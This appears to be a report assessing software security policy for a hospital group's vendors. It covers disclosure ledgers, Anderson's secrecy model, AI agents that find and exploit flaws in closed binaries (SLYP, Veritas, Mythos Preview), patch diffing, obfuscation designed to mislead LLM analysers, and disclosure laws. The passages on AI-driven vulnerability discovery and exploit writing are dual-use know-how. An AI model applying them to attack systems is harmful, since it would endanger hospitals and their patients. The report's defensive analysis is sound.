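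Leaving the search to vendors works worst for products that they no longer support. Four of the nine Check Point version branches affected in June were no longer supported. The vendor earns little from such a product and would like the customer to buy a newer one, so it has almost no reason to look for flaws in the old one. It also can't look for them if it has gone bankrupt.

A search of the current version can put owners of the old one in more danger. Suppose GateVPN 8 and 9 share certificate code, and the vendor supports only version 9. The vendor's model finds a flaw, and the vendor patches version 9. Anyone who compares version 9 before and after the patch can find the flaw and use it against every hospital still running version 8. At a minimum, the vendor should state whether each flaw affects unsupported versions. Hospitals should also ask for an end-of-support date before they buy,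 and budget for a replacement by then.

### How a vendor could make its search believable

Anthropic's ledger uses a technique that closed-source vendors could copy. When Anthropic enters a finding, it publishes only the hash of a file that records where the flaw is, how to reproduce it and how severe it seems. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the details become public once the disclosure period has ended, and anyone can then recompute the hash and compare it with the one published earlier.

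Suppose GateVPN's vendor confirms a flaw on 1 March and publishes the hash that day. It releases a patch on 20 April and the full record on 20 May. If the record's hash matches the one published on 1 March, the hospital knows that the vendor was aware of the flaw by then and took 50 days to fix it. Without the hash, the vendor could claim to have found the flaw on 10 April. Until the patch is released, attackers learn only that GateVPN has one more unfixed flaw, because the hash doesn't reveal where it is.

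The date is reliable only if the vendor publishes the hash promptly. Anthropic updates its ledger in large batches and takes the dates from its own records, so an outsider can't confirm them to the day. A vendor could do better by sending each hash to an independent timestamping service. Hashes also can't expose a finding that the vendor never entered, so it would need to publish some other things as well:

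| What the vendor publishes | What the hospital learns | How it could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The hash of each confirmed flaw, and later the full record | How long fixes take, and whether the vendor changed its severity rating | The vendor leaves out embarrassing flaws |
| The versions and parts of the code it searched, with the date and the model | Whether the search covered old code such as IKEv1 | The search was superficial |
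| The number of flaws still open, including those it has decided not to fix | Whether the backlog is growing | The vendor delays confirming flaws |
| Every correction, with the reason | Whether the vendor admits mistakes | Some corrections never appear |

Anthropic's totals for reports to maintainers fell between October and November because it found that many of the reports were duplicates, and it explained this on the dashboard. A vendor that published and explained a similar correction would look more honest than one whose figures only improved.

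Some vendors will resist on legal grounds, since a dated ledger of unfixed flaws could help a claimant in court. The hospital could make the ledger a condition of its next contract, preferably together with other buyers. It should also judge vendors by how many flaws they fix and how quickly, not by the length of the ledger.

A ledger works better for the VPN than for the payroll service. Once the GateVPN record is public, a researcher can install the old version, try the attack and see whether the flaw was as serious as the vendor said. The payroll vendor replaces the old version on its own servers. Nobody outside the company has a copy, so the hospital would need an auditor who could test the flaw before the vendor fixed it.

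## Does withholding source code still slow attackers?

Under several of the six views, vendors would show their code, or at least facts about it, to somebody outside the company. Vendors can object that secrecy protects their customers, because attackers without the source code must work harder to find flaws. That argument was fair when reverse engineering took experts weeks, but AI models have made it much weaker for software that attackers can install on their own machines, such as the hospital group's VPN. It is still reasonable for the payroll service, which runs only on the vendor's servers.

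### Anderson's equivalence argument

Secrecy hinders attackers, but it also hinders people who would report the flaws they find. Anderson (2005), in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, argued that under ideal conditions these two effects cancel out exactly.

His starting point was a model of how testing makes software more reliable. Testers find the most obvious bugs first. Ten minutes of testing might turn up a bug that appears every ten minutes on average, while a million hours should turn up most of the bugs that appear more often than once in a million hours. Fixing them leaves only rarer ones. After testing time *t*, the rate at which further testing finds new failures is roughly

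*E* ≈ *K*/*t*

where *K* measures how bad the code was to begin with. Twice as much testing halves the failure rate, and the average wait for the next failure is *t*/*K*.

The formula comes from adding up many bugs of different rarity. A bug that appears at rate *ε* has a chance of exp(−*εt*) of surviving *t* hours of testing, and if it survives, it adds *ε* to the failure rate. Suppose a program has as many bugs that appear once in 100 to 1,000 hours as bugs that appear once in 1,000 to 10,000 hours, and so on up the scale. The density of bugs at rate *ε* is then *K*/*ε*, and the sum over all rates is

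*E* = ∫ *ε* × (*K*/*ε*) × exp(−*εt*) d*ε* = *K*/*t*

Anderson sketches a proof that large, well-tested programs end up close to this spread.

Now suppose that withholding the source code makes every bug *λ* times harder to find. Attackers search *λ* times more slowly, which divides the failure rate by *λ*. But if the testers didn't have the source code either, their *t* hours of work were worth only *t*/*λ*, which multiplies the failure rate by *λ*:

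*E* ≈ (1/*λ*) × *K*/(*t*/*λ*) = *K*/*t*

The *λ* cancels, so attackers need as long as they would if everybody had the source code. For example, take a program with *K* = 10 that testers have worked on for a million hours, and let *λ* be 4. (Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for mature systems.)

| Who has the source code | What the testing was worth | Attacker's average time to find a flaw |
|---|---|---|
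| Testers and attackers | 1,000,000 hours | 100,000 hours |
| Neither | 250,000 hours | 100,000 hours |
| Only the testers | 1,000,000 hours | 400,000 hours |

The last row shows the vendor's case for secrecy. Its own staff search the source code while attackers have only the binary, so attackers need four times as long. Anderson thought this advantage would be small for large commercial products. Dozens of employees might test such a product with the source code, but tens of thousands of outsiders then test a pre-release version without it. The outsiders do so much more testing that the employees' advantage soon stops mattering.

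### How AI changes the sum

AI could make secrecy more valuable, because a vendor can now search its source code far more thoroughly than any number of outside testers could search the binary. But attackers can also use AI, which speeds up every search and reduces *λ* if models can read binaries nearly as well as source code.

Suppose that an hour of searching with AI is worth 100 hours without it, and that *λ* is only 1.25 for a model. Both figures are invented. The vendor has the source code throughout and spends the same million hours as before.

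| Vendor searches | Attacker searches | Attacker's average time to find a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | The binary, without AI | 400,000 hours |
| Without AI | The binary, with AI | 1,250 hours |
| Without AI | The source code, with AI | 1,000 hours |
| With AI | The binary, with AI | 125,000 hours |
| With AI | The source code, with AI | 100,000 hours |

Once attackers have AI, keeping the code secret makes their search only 25% longer, while the vendor's own use of AI makes it 100 times longer. So the hospital should care much more about whether the vendor has searched its code than whether the code is secret.

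The model simplifies by assuming that bugs are independent, that people find them at random and that a fix reaches every customer at once. Anderson pointed out that attackers will look for ways to break the symmetry. For instance, experienced testers know that most bugs are in recently added code, and source code makes it easier to see which parts are new. The most important unknown is the true value of *λ* for an AI model.

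### How a model searches a binary

AI systems that search binaries generally work in four steps:

1. **Decompile.** A conventional program does this step. The model may then tidy up the resulting code and suggest names for its parts.
2. **Trace.** The model follows data from a point where an outsider can supply it, such as a login request, through the functions that handle it.
3. **Form a hypothesis.** The model might suspect, for example, that the program writes past the end of the memory it has set aside.
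4. **Confirm.** The model writes a test, runs the program on an isolated machine and checks whether it crashes in the predicted way. If it doesn't, the model revises the test or drops the idea.

The last step removes most false alarms, but it works only for flaws that cause a crash or another visible memory error. Check Point's certificate mistake let strangers in without causing a crash. Models can also find mistakes of that kind. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model recognised that a login function should admit only authorised users, and that it found several ways around such checks in open-source software. The paper adds that such findings are harder to verify because no crash confirms them.

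### What SLYP found in Windows

*Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) reports the most detailed test on commercial binaries. Their system, SLYP, gives a general-purpose model tools for reading binaries and running tests under a debugger. They tried it on 20 Windows COM objects, components through which one program requests a service from another. Some of these components have more privileges than the programs that call them, so a flaw can let an ordinary program take over part of the computer.

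The 20 objects had 379 functions that an outside program could call, and 64 of these were vulnerable. All the flaws were race conditions, in which two requests arrive at nearly the same time and interfere with each other. For example, one request might release memory that the other is still using.

Lee and colleagues compared SLYP with two ordinary coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and with COMRace++, their improved version of an older tool that uses fixed rules to look for race conditions. They also divided the flaws into 40 cases and asked each AI system to confirm them by crashing the program.

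| System | Model | Vulnerable functions found, of 64 | False alarms | Cases confirmed by a crash, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLYP | GPT-5.4 | 64 | 2 | 23 |
| SLYP | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 4 | 27 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 61 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 17 | 0 |
| COMRace++, at its most thorough | None | 35 | 216 | Not tested |

SLYP's best confirmation rate was 67.5 percent. The coding agents confirmed nothing because they couldn't run a test and see the result. When Lee and colleagues gave them SLYP's tools, Codex found 64 of the vulnerable functions and confirmed 22 cases, while Claude Code found 62 and confirmed 26. So an attacker would need good tools, but not a specially built agent.

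Removing tools from SLYP barely affected its ability to find flaws but made confirming them much harder. With GPT-5.4 and only basic tools for reading binaries, it found 62 of the 64 flaws and took 6.5 minutes per object instead of 35, but it confirmed only two cases, down from 23. Weaker models also did much better at finding than at confirming. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the six models tested, found 42 vulnerable functions, more than COMRace++ did, but confirmed only five cases.

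Lee and colleagues report how much text the models processed but not what it cost. With Opus 4.6, a search took about 3.4 million tokens and 14 minutes per object, and each confirmation attempt took 7.7 million tokens. Ziegler (2026) writes in *Mythos for Offensive Security* that Mythos Preview would cost five times as much per token as an Opus model, which implies about $5 per million input tokens for Opus. At that price, three searches of all 20 objects and one confirmation attempt on each of the 40 cases would cost around $2,600. This rough estimate excludes the researchers' time, which was considerable because they checked every reported flaw by hand.

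SLYP has also been profitable. Across this test and later ones, it found 39 zero-days in Windows, 31 in services and eight in the core of the operating system. Microsoft has assigned 23 CVEs and paid $203,000 in bounties. A criminal group could have run the same searches and kept the flaws secret.

A score of 64 out of 64 exaggerates what SLYP can do. The 64 are the flaws that the three AI systems or earlier researchers found, so flaws that everyone missed don't lower the score. Lee and colleagues ran each search three times and used the best result for each object. They also told the systems what kind of flaw to look for, which an attacker starting on an unfamiliar VPN wouldn't know.

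SLYP also used the debug symbols Microsoft publishes for Windows, files that give the original names of many functions. It might not have this advantage with the hospital's VPN. A function called "SetPrintTicket" is easier to understand than one known only by its address. Lee and colleagues didn't test SLYP without these names, so we can't tell from their results how much the names helped. A VPN whose vendor strips its binaries and publishes no symbols would be a harder target.

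### Stripped binaries, and the same programs with source

In *Veritas*, Zheng, Jana and colleagues (2026) tested a system of the same name on binaries stripped of function and variable names. They compiled the binaries from ten open-source projects with 20 known flaws. All the flaws were out-of-bounds errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for a piece of data. The system found 18 of the 20.

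Veritas first uses a conventional program to trace every route by which outside data could reach a risky memory operation. A model then examines one route at a time rather than the whole binary, and a group of AI agents tests each suspected flaw on the running program. Zheng and colleagues checked 957 suspected flaws this way, and only two of those that Veritas confirmed were false alarms. Finding a suspected flaw cost $0.30 and testing it cost $1.79, so a full search of a program with the average 188 suspected flaws would cost about $390. Veritas also found a new flaw, which received a CVE, in a macOS library that opens 3D scene files.

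Because the projects are open source, Zheng and colleagues could also run Claude Code on the same programs with their source code. This is close to the comparison that would measure *λ*:

| System | What it could see | Flaws found, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Source code | 7 |
| Claude Code with extra instructions for auditing C programs | Source code | 5 |
| Claude Code with extra instructions and tools for binaries | Stripped binary | 5 |
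| Veritas | Stripped binary | 18 |

Claude Code found at most two fewer flaws when it searched the binaries instead of the source code. The search method mattered far more, since Veritas found 11 more flaws in the binaries than Claude Code found in the source. In one case, Claude Code examined the right function in the source but dismissed the flaw because it overlooked that the program multiplied a number by eight before reserving memory. Veritas also found flaws in four projects where Claude Code had found none in the source, and Claude Code found flaws in two of those four when it searched the binaries. A vendor that searches only its source code may therefore miss flaws that an attacker finds in the binary.

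The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of source-code access, because the instructions and tools also differed, and 20 flaws are too few to estimate *λ*. Two features of the test probably made the binaries unusually easy to read. Zheng and colleagues switched off the compiler's optimisations, which rearrange code to make it faster and which most vendors leave on. The model may also have seen these public projects' source code in training, which it couldn't have done with a commercial VPN.

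There is also evidence that models still struggle to understand binaries. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from the Claude and GPT-5 families on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles. Each puzzle hides a secret text in a small program, and the solver has to work out the program's logic to recover it. On the hard puzzles, the models could usually take the program apart but failed to work out what it was doing. Few of these attempts succeeded with a bigger budget or more time to reason, and newer or more expensive models weren't reliably better.

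Some of the successes weren't genuine either. For puzzles from one of the two collections, models could produce the secret text from the description alone, presumably because somebody had published the solution. Recall can't explain SLYP's zero-days, which nobody had published. The puzzles may also be a harder test than ordinary software, because their designers made them confusing on purpose. Still, *Reveree* suggests that for some binaries, *λ* remains large however much an attacker spends on computing.

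### Anthropic's findings in closed products

Anthropic has tested a stronger model on a wider range of closed products, but has published much less about the results. According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview first reconstructed plausible source code from a stripped binary. Anthropic's staff then had it search both the reconstruction and the original binary for flaws many times. The staff worked offline and followed the rules of each vendor's bug bounty.

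By April 2026 this work had uncovered flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems. Some would let an attacker crash servers remotely, firmware flaws gave full control of smartphones, and others let an ordinary user of a desktop computer take it over. No vendor had yet fixed any of them, so Carlini and colleagues named no products. They published hashes of the documents for two findings (a way past a smartphone's lock screen and a remote crash of an operating system) and promised to release the documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw to its vendor. For any flaw reported by the day they published their account, the document would be due by 20 August.

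A hash on its own is weak evidence. It shows that Anthropic had some file on that date, and Carlini and colleagues concede that the file could be empty. They also don't say how many closed products the model searched without success, or what the searches cost. SLYP's results are more modest but easier to trust, because Microsoft confirmed them and the CVEs are public.

Carlini and colleagues expect AI to weaken defences that work mainly by making an attack tedious, because a model can get through tedious steps quickly and in large numbers. Defences that put up a hard barrier should hold up better. The researchers were writing about protections inside operating systems, but withholding source code also works mainly by making an attack tedious, since a patient attacker could always work out what a program does from its binary.

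### What a patch gives away

Attackers can skip most of the search for a flaw by waiting for a patch. They compare the old and new binaries function by function, and look among the changed functions for signs of a security fix, such as a new check on the length of a message. Many customers are still running the old version, which lacks that check.

Before AI, a vendor could hope that a fix would go unnoticed among hundreds of unrelated changes. Those changes now offer little protection. In Netskope's test, Mythos Preview picked out several real fixes from the binaries alone.

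Turning a known flaw into an exploit has become cheaper too. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an open-source operating system. The model chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. One of the most complicated took less than a day and cost under $2,000. A skilled researcher used to need days or weeks for each flaw. Linux fixes are public as source code, while an attacker on a closed product also has to compare the binaries from before and after a fix, but that extra step looks small given Netskope's result.

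Suppose GateVPN's vendor releases a patch, and the hospital takes ten days to test and install it. An attacker who needs two weeks to build an exploit from the patch will be too late, but one who can build it in a day using a model will have nine days to attack. Keeping the source code secret used to account for some of those two weeks, but the hospital can no longer rely on that delay.

Secrecy still slows attackers in one way. Open-source projects often publish a fix in their code before most users can install it, and attackers can start studying it immediately. A closed-source vendor reveals nothing until it releases the patch.

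### Making the code harder for a model to read

A vendor can try to raise *λ* again through obfuscation, rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but is harder to understand. In Anderson's model this is ideal for the vendor, because its staff keep the readable version and only outsiders have to work with the obfuscated one.

Ordinary obfuscation renames variables and functions, scrambles text and rearranges the order of steps. Tian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection*, argue that this gives too little protection against AI, because a capable model can still trace data through the program. Their system, AntiAgent, instead tries to mislead the model. For example, it might add code that appears to clean up dangerous input but doesn't change what the program does with it, which can lead the model to classify the input as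 safe.

AntiAgent found its tricks by trial and error. It altered programs with known flaws, observed how an AI agent analysed each version, and kept the alterations that misled the agent. It then turned them into general rules that it could apply to new programs without first locating their flaws.

Tian and colleagues tested AntiAgent's rules on 40 real JavaScript applications with four AI agents. The agents found 52.0 to 60.7 percent fewer flaws in the altered programs than in the originals. Claude Code, which had found every flaw in the originals, found 45 percent of them after the changes. A conventional obfuscator reduced the number of flaws found by less for every agent. It also broke some of the programs and made them take about two and a half times as long to run. AntiAgent slowed the programs by 11 percent, and none of the projects' own tests failed because of it.

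This is a real obstacle, but if a model could otherwise find 20 flaws in a product, it would still find about nine, and an attacker needs only one. The agents in the test were also unprepared for these tricks. A model trained on obfuscated programs might learn to ignore code that has no effect, and the vendor would then need new tricks. The test covered JavaScript, which usually reaches users as readable text, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on the compiled binary of a VPN.

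Obfuscation would mislead the hospital's contractor as much as it misleads a criminal, and it would leave all the flaws in place. If a vendor obfuscates its product, the hospital has more reason to insist that somebody with access to the original code search it for flaws.

### Rare software

Secrecy may protect unusual products better than popular ones. Schneier on Security points out that language models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers and well-known open-source projects. That data mostly lacks industrial control systems, custom-built financial software and the firmware of medical devices, which hospitals have in large numbers.

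It is uncertain how much protection withholding source code still gives. Ziegler of XBOW, a security firm that tested Mythos Preview before its release, reports that the model reasoned well about unusual firmware, including combinations of processor and operating system that it couldn't have handled by matching familiar patterns. This is the testers' impression, not a measured result. Attackers may find it harder to get equipment to test on than to analyze the code. To confirm a flaw in an infusion pump, for example, an attacker needs either a pump or software that imitates one.

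Those difficulties also discourage researchers, so flaws in rare products may go unfound until someone takes an interest. Anderson gives the example of the security processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs, which had been around for some 20 years with little attention from outside the payment industry. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology lost most of its value. If AI reduces the effort needed to examine a product, the same could happen to more products.

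### Services whose binary nobody outside has

Attackers without a copy of the hospital's payroll service have no patches to compare and must run their tests on the vendor's servers, where the vendor can record the requests and block the senders. The vendor would easily notice a search like SLYP's, which crashes a program repeatedly until a test works.

However, part of the service runs in the employees' browsers, and the vendor has to send that part, usually JavaScript, to anyone who opens the page. Tian and colleagues cite a case reported by Anthropic in which an attacker got into an online service through a flaw of this kind. The attacker then used Claude Code to explore the service's internal interfaces and copied customers' data.

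XBOW has measured how much source code helps in attacks on websites. It tested AI systems on open-source web applications with known flaws and counted a success only when the system proved it could exploit the flaw. Ziegler reports that Mythos Preview's success rate fell more without access to the running site than without the source code. If that holds for the payroll service, attackers already have the more useful kind of access, because they can reach the running service.

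There are reasons to doubt that XBOW's result answers this question. XBOW sells tests of live websites, so the result suits its business. Proving that an attack works is bound to be harder without a site to attack, however useful the source code is. The model may have remembered parts of these public applications from training, in which case it wasn't really working without the source. And the running sites were XBOW's own copies, so nobody was watching for suspicious requests or blocking them.

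Source code did help when the models had both. Mythos Preview missed 42 percent fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 when neither had the source code, and 55 percent fewer when both did. The payroll vendor therefore has better grounds for secrecy than the VPN vendor. It also has more to lose if someone steals the code from its servers, because attackers could then search in private for any flaws the vendor had missed.

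## Does outside pressure change what vendors do?

Deadlines, laws and lawsuits help the hospital group only if vendors respond to them. A vendor can change its paperwork, for example by publishing an address for reports of flaws. It can also patch known flaws faster or ship fewer flaws. The hospital group would benefit most from fewer flaws. But researchers have mostly measured paperwork and patching speed, which are easier to see from outside, and the best evidence is about speed.

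### Patch times before and after publication

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues tested whether vendors patch a flaw sooner once it is public. For flaws from the early 2000s, a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day if the flaw was public.

Suppose the vendor of GateVPN, the invented product, has a 1 percent chance of releasing a patch on any given day while a flaw is secret. The hospital then waits an average of 100 days for the patch. If publishing the flaw raises the daily chance to 2.5 percent, the average wait falls to 40 days, but attackers know about the flaw that whole time.

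Arora and colleagues also found that open-source vendors released patches faster than closed-source ones, and that vendors responded faster to severe flaws. The hospital's vendors are closed-source and so belong to the slower group, whose longer delays outside pressure could shorten by more.

The main weakness is that nobody chose at random which flaws to publish. When The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted the study's unadjusted figures, the curves didn't show the expected benefit from publication. That could happen if researchers report the worst flaws privately and vendors fix those first, because secret flaws would then get quick patches even if secrecy slowed vendors down. Arora and colleagues adjusted for severity, but other differences may remain. For example, a researcher may publish a flaw because the vendor is ignoring it, which would make publication look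 less effective than it is.

*Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) later used similar methods to study other influences on patch times, combining the US government's vulnerability database with information from vendors' websites. It found that vendors patched flaws that exposed or corrupted data faster than flaws that only made a system unavailable, and concluded that vendors react faster under legislative pressure. That is plausible, since laws on privacy and financial records punish exposed or corrupted data more than outages. But customers also care more about stolen data than about a crash, so vendors might have patched those flaws faster even without the laws.

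Publishing a flaw before a patch is available has since become less common, at least for some software. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) traced the history of 312 flaws reported in Java software after 2017, and found that most vendors released the fix before announcing the flaw. Vendors now face the threat of publication more often than publication itself, and Arora and colleagues didn't measure how well a threat works.

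### How often vendors meet Google's deadline

Google's Project Zero makes that threat every time it reports a flaw. Its early results, quoted in AskWoody's *Google Project Zero*, cover roughly the team's first four and a half years. The later rows of the table come from counting the entries in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* and in the team's list for 2026. Those rows include only reports that needed a fix and whose 90 days had run out.

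| When the team reported the flaws | Reports | Fixed within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2019 | 1,434 | 1,224 (85%) |
| June to December 2025 | 38 | 25 (66%) |
| January to early August 2026 | 46 | 37 (80%) |

Many late fixes were only slightly late. Vendors patched another 174 of the early flaws within the 14 extra days the team sometimes allows, and the team disclosed the remaining 36 without a patch. Eight of the late fixes in the 2025 group also arrived within two weeks of the deadline. The slowest three fixes took about 200 days each, all for BigWave, a video component in Google's own Pixel phones.

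Schoen (2022), writing for Project Zero, reported that vendors' average time to fix a flaw fell from about 80 days to 52 over three years. By then, vendors had fixed 351 of the 376 flaws the team reported between 2019 and 2021. Newer figures don't show further improvement, but the groups compared are small and contain different products.

These figures cover only flaws with a deadline, so there is no comparison group. The closest substitute is the period before Google's researchers set deadlines, when many fixes took over six months. Vendors may also respond better to Project Zero than they would to a hospital's contractor, because the team is famous, its reports are reliable and vendors know it will publish.

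The 2026 list still shows open-source developers ahead. They fixed its five Linux kernel flaws in an average of 21 days. Samsung's mobile division averaged 69 days for the eight flaws it had fixed and had missed the deadline on another. But the list counts a Linux flaw as fixed on the day the fix enters the public code, and phone makers and other companies then have to build that fix into their products. Google Project Zero has a column for the date the first user's device received protection, and the entry is "Unknown" for all five Linux flaws. A buyer may therefore gain less from open-source developers' speed than the averages suggest.

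### What Britain's product security law changed

Since April 2024, British law has set security rules for consumer products that connect to a network, such as doorbells and baby monitors. *Regulations*, the government's guide, lists three requirements: no universal or easily guessed default passwords, published instructions for reporting security problems, and a published minimum period for security updates.

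A yearly survey that began in 2018 shows what happened to the reporting instructions. For the latest edition, Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT*, checked the websites of 491 manufacturers whose products sold well at large retailers around the world. The share that gave researchers a way to report a flaw had developed as follows:

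| 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7% | 13.3% | 18.9% | 21.6% | 27.1% | 24.0% | 35.6% | 40.5% |

It is unclear how much the law increased the share of manufacturers with a vulnerability disclosure policy, because that share was already rising. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Neve and Rogers, 2024), the first edition after the law took effect, recorded an increase of almost 12 percentage points in 2024. In 2022, the researchers had extended the existing trend and predicted a share of slightly under 40 percent for 2025, which is almost exactly what they later found. In 2023 they added many manufacturers, the share fell, and the prediction for 2025 dropped below 35 percent. The law therefore added almost nothing if measured against the 2022 forecast, but more than five percentage points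 if measured against the 2023 forecast.

A narrower measure provides better evidence that the law had an effect. British rules also require manufacturers to say when a researcher can expect a reply and updates. The share of manufacturers with a policy that gave some timeline more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, and reached 27.7 percent in 2025. Some of the new policies mention the British law by name, which is hard to explain unless the law prompted them, although manufacturers may have copied its wording into policies they were going to publish anyway.

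Panesar and colleagues also checked whether the makers of the most popular connected products at 14 retailers had a disclosure policy. The table shows the share that did.

| Retailers in | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 73% | 86% |
| Rest of Europe | 61% | 77% |
| United States | 45% | 78% |

The United States had the largest increase, although it had no equivalent national law. Manufacturers sell the same products in many countries, so a British law could have changed policies that American buyers see. Part of the increase may also come from a change in the sample, because the researchers looked at 29 manufacturers at Walmart in 2024 but just the top 15 in 2025, and the most popular brands are more likely to have a policy. The choice of sample matters in other surveys too. Consumer Reports' *Who Ya' Gonna Call?* found that 28 percent of 75 makers of popular devices lacked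 an easily found way to report a flaw, compared with 59 percent of the manufacturers in Panesar and colleagues' much longer list.

Of the 48 makers of business devices that Panesar and colleagues track, 44 had a disclosure policy in both 2024 and 2025, even though the British rules cover only consumer products. The hospital's VPN vendor is more like these companies than like a maker of consumer devices, so a law requiring a disclosure policy would change little for vendors of its kind.

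### When the policy is only paperwork

Publishing a policy doesn't guarantee that a vendor answers reports. The barbecue maker Weber seems to have adopted its policy because of the British law. It receives reports through HackerOne, which handles them for vendors and publishes how often each client responds within the recommended times. Weber did so for 33 percent of reports, and the exercise-bike company Peloton for 11 percent. Some of those reports may have concerned hardware flaws that take a long time to investigate, but a buyer can still learn more from these percentages than from the policies.

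Other companies didn't maintain their contact information for researchers. Tefal's product manuals directed researchers to a web page that no longer loaded, and the security contact file of Life360, which makes tracking devices, had expired almost three years earlier. Panesar and colleagues also describe a 2018 case in which a researcher found that the City of York's recycling app exposed other users' personal data. He reported the flaw through the council's own programme, but the council reported him to the police, who found that he had committed no offence.

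A requirement that changes only paperwork can make it harder for buyers to choose. Suppose half of all vendors are careful, and that without a law, 80 percent of the careful vendors and 20 percent of the careless ones publish a disclosure policy. A vendor with a policy then has an 80 percent chance of being careful. If a law makes every vendor publish one, that chance falls to 50 percent, and the policy no longer helps the hospital choose. The law may still be worthwhile because it gives researchers an address to write to, but the hospital then has to ask for something harder to copy, such as response times.

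Enforcement could make vendors follow their policies, and British law allows fines of up to £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards, publishes enforcement actions every six months. The actions it listed for October 2025 to March 2026 all concerned construction products or general product safety. One involved a network cable, but the problem was its fire rating. The law firm CMS describes the regulator's approach to connected products so far as "proportionate and pragmatic". Private warnings may have had some effect, but the public record gives vendors little reason to fear enforcement.

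### Rules for medical devices and the CRA

American rules for medical devices have a stronger means of enforcement, because the Food and Drug Administration can refuse permission to sell a new device. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required makers of connected devices to include in their applications for that permission a plan for handling vulnerabilities, evidence of secure development and patching processes, and an SBOM.

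No published study seems to have tested whether devices approved under section 524B have fewer flaws or get faster patches. A simple comparison with older devices wouldn't show whether the rule caused any difference, because new devices also contain newer operating systems and components. The rule also doesn't cover most of the equipment already on hospital wards, unless the manufacturer makes a change that needs a new application. It has no effect on the VPN or the payroll service, because neither is a medical device.

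There is even less evidence about the CRA. Its reporting duty is less than three months old, the reports are confidential, and there seem to be no published counts of reports or penalties. Surveys of readiness don't measure what vendors do. In a Linux Foundation survey published in March 2025, 62 percent of respondents had little or no familiarity with the CRA, but they were mostly people involved in open-source software, and a company that doesn't know about the law may still patch quickly.

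Panesar and colleagues found that specialists were confused too. They asked several experts, including some who had worked on the CRA's technical standards, what vendors would have to do about reports from researchers, and got no consistent answer. Some mixed up these obligations with the duty to report attacks to the authorities. A draft standard would have let vendors use an ordinary customer service address for security reports, which Panesar and colleagues say has failed disastrously in the past. If that option remains, many vendors could comply without getting any better at handling reports.

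### What share prices do to vendors

Investors might punish careless vendors even if no law does. *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors* (Telang and Wattal, 2005; journal version 2007) tested this with 147 announcements about 18 companies. It used an event study, which estimates how a company's shares would have moved without the announcement and subtracts that from how they actually moved. For example, if a vendor's shares were expected to rise by 0.5 percent based on the rest of the market but fell by 0.1 percent, the estimated effect is −0.6 percent.

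In the study, vendors lost an average of about 0.6 percent of their market value when a flaw became public. For a company worth $1 billion, that is $6 million, far more than a search of old code costs. Vendors lost more if the flaw was severe or if they had no patch ready, so the market seemed to reward the behaviour that buyers want.

The older study's estimate that each announced vulnerability costs a vendor 0.6 percent of its value is out of date. Microsoft fixed 570 vulnerabilities in its July 2026 release, and at that rate it would have lost 97 percent of its value in a day. Investors now expect large vendors to publish many flaws. The study's announcements also came mostly from the press, which covers only unusual flaws.

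Anwar, Khormali and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the Cost of Software Vulnerabilities*, tried to avoid that bias by starting from all 101,580 flaws in the US government's database up to May 2018. They used a neural network to predict the share prices of publicly traded vendors. Their results varied greatly by vendor and industry, and a flaw's severity correlated only weakly with its effect on the share price (about 0.11).

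Their method has serious problems, though. They counted a flaw as harmful if the share price was below the prediction on any of three days, by any amount. A price that moves at random will usually meet that test. They also report an average fall of 248 percent for Cisco on the third day, which is impossible, since a share can't lose more than 100 percent of its value. The study is therefore weak evidence either for or against an effect.

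*Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a more careful study, examined attacks on companies from 2012 to 2022 rather than flaws in their products. It corrected for two common errors. The first is ignoring that share prices swing more than usual after bad news, which makes a large fall less unusual than it looks. The second is treating companies' losses as independent evidence when, for example, ten technology companies report incidents in the same bad week for technology shares. After these corrections, the study found no statistically significant effect on share prices across the market as a whole.

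This makes share prices the least convincing source of pressure on the hospital's vendors. Some companies surely suffer after a scandal, but a vendor that expects shareholders not to react to an ordinary flaw has no reason to look for flaws on their behalf. Many smaller vendors also have no publicly traded shares.

### Whether liability makes products safer

Researchers have almost no direct evidence on whether liability makes software vendors ship fewer flaws. American contracts usually prevent customers from recovering much, so there are few cases to study. The EU's new directive covers only products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so nobody has yet made a claim under it. Lawsuits are rare even when personal data has leaked. Anwar and colleagues cite research that found only 4 percent of reported American data breaches led to litigation in federal court.

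The nearest evidence from computer security is about breach notification laws, which require companies to tell people when their data has been stolen. American states passed these laws at different times, so Sasha Romanosky and colleagues could compare identity theft in states that had one with states that didn't yet. They found the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 percent on average. This is better evidence than any of the disclosure-policy surveys because it measures harm to people.

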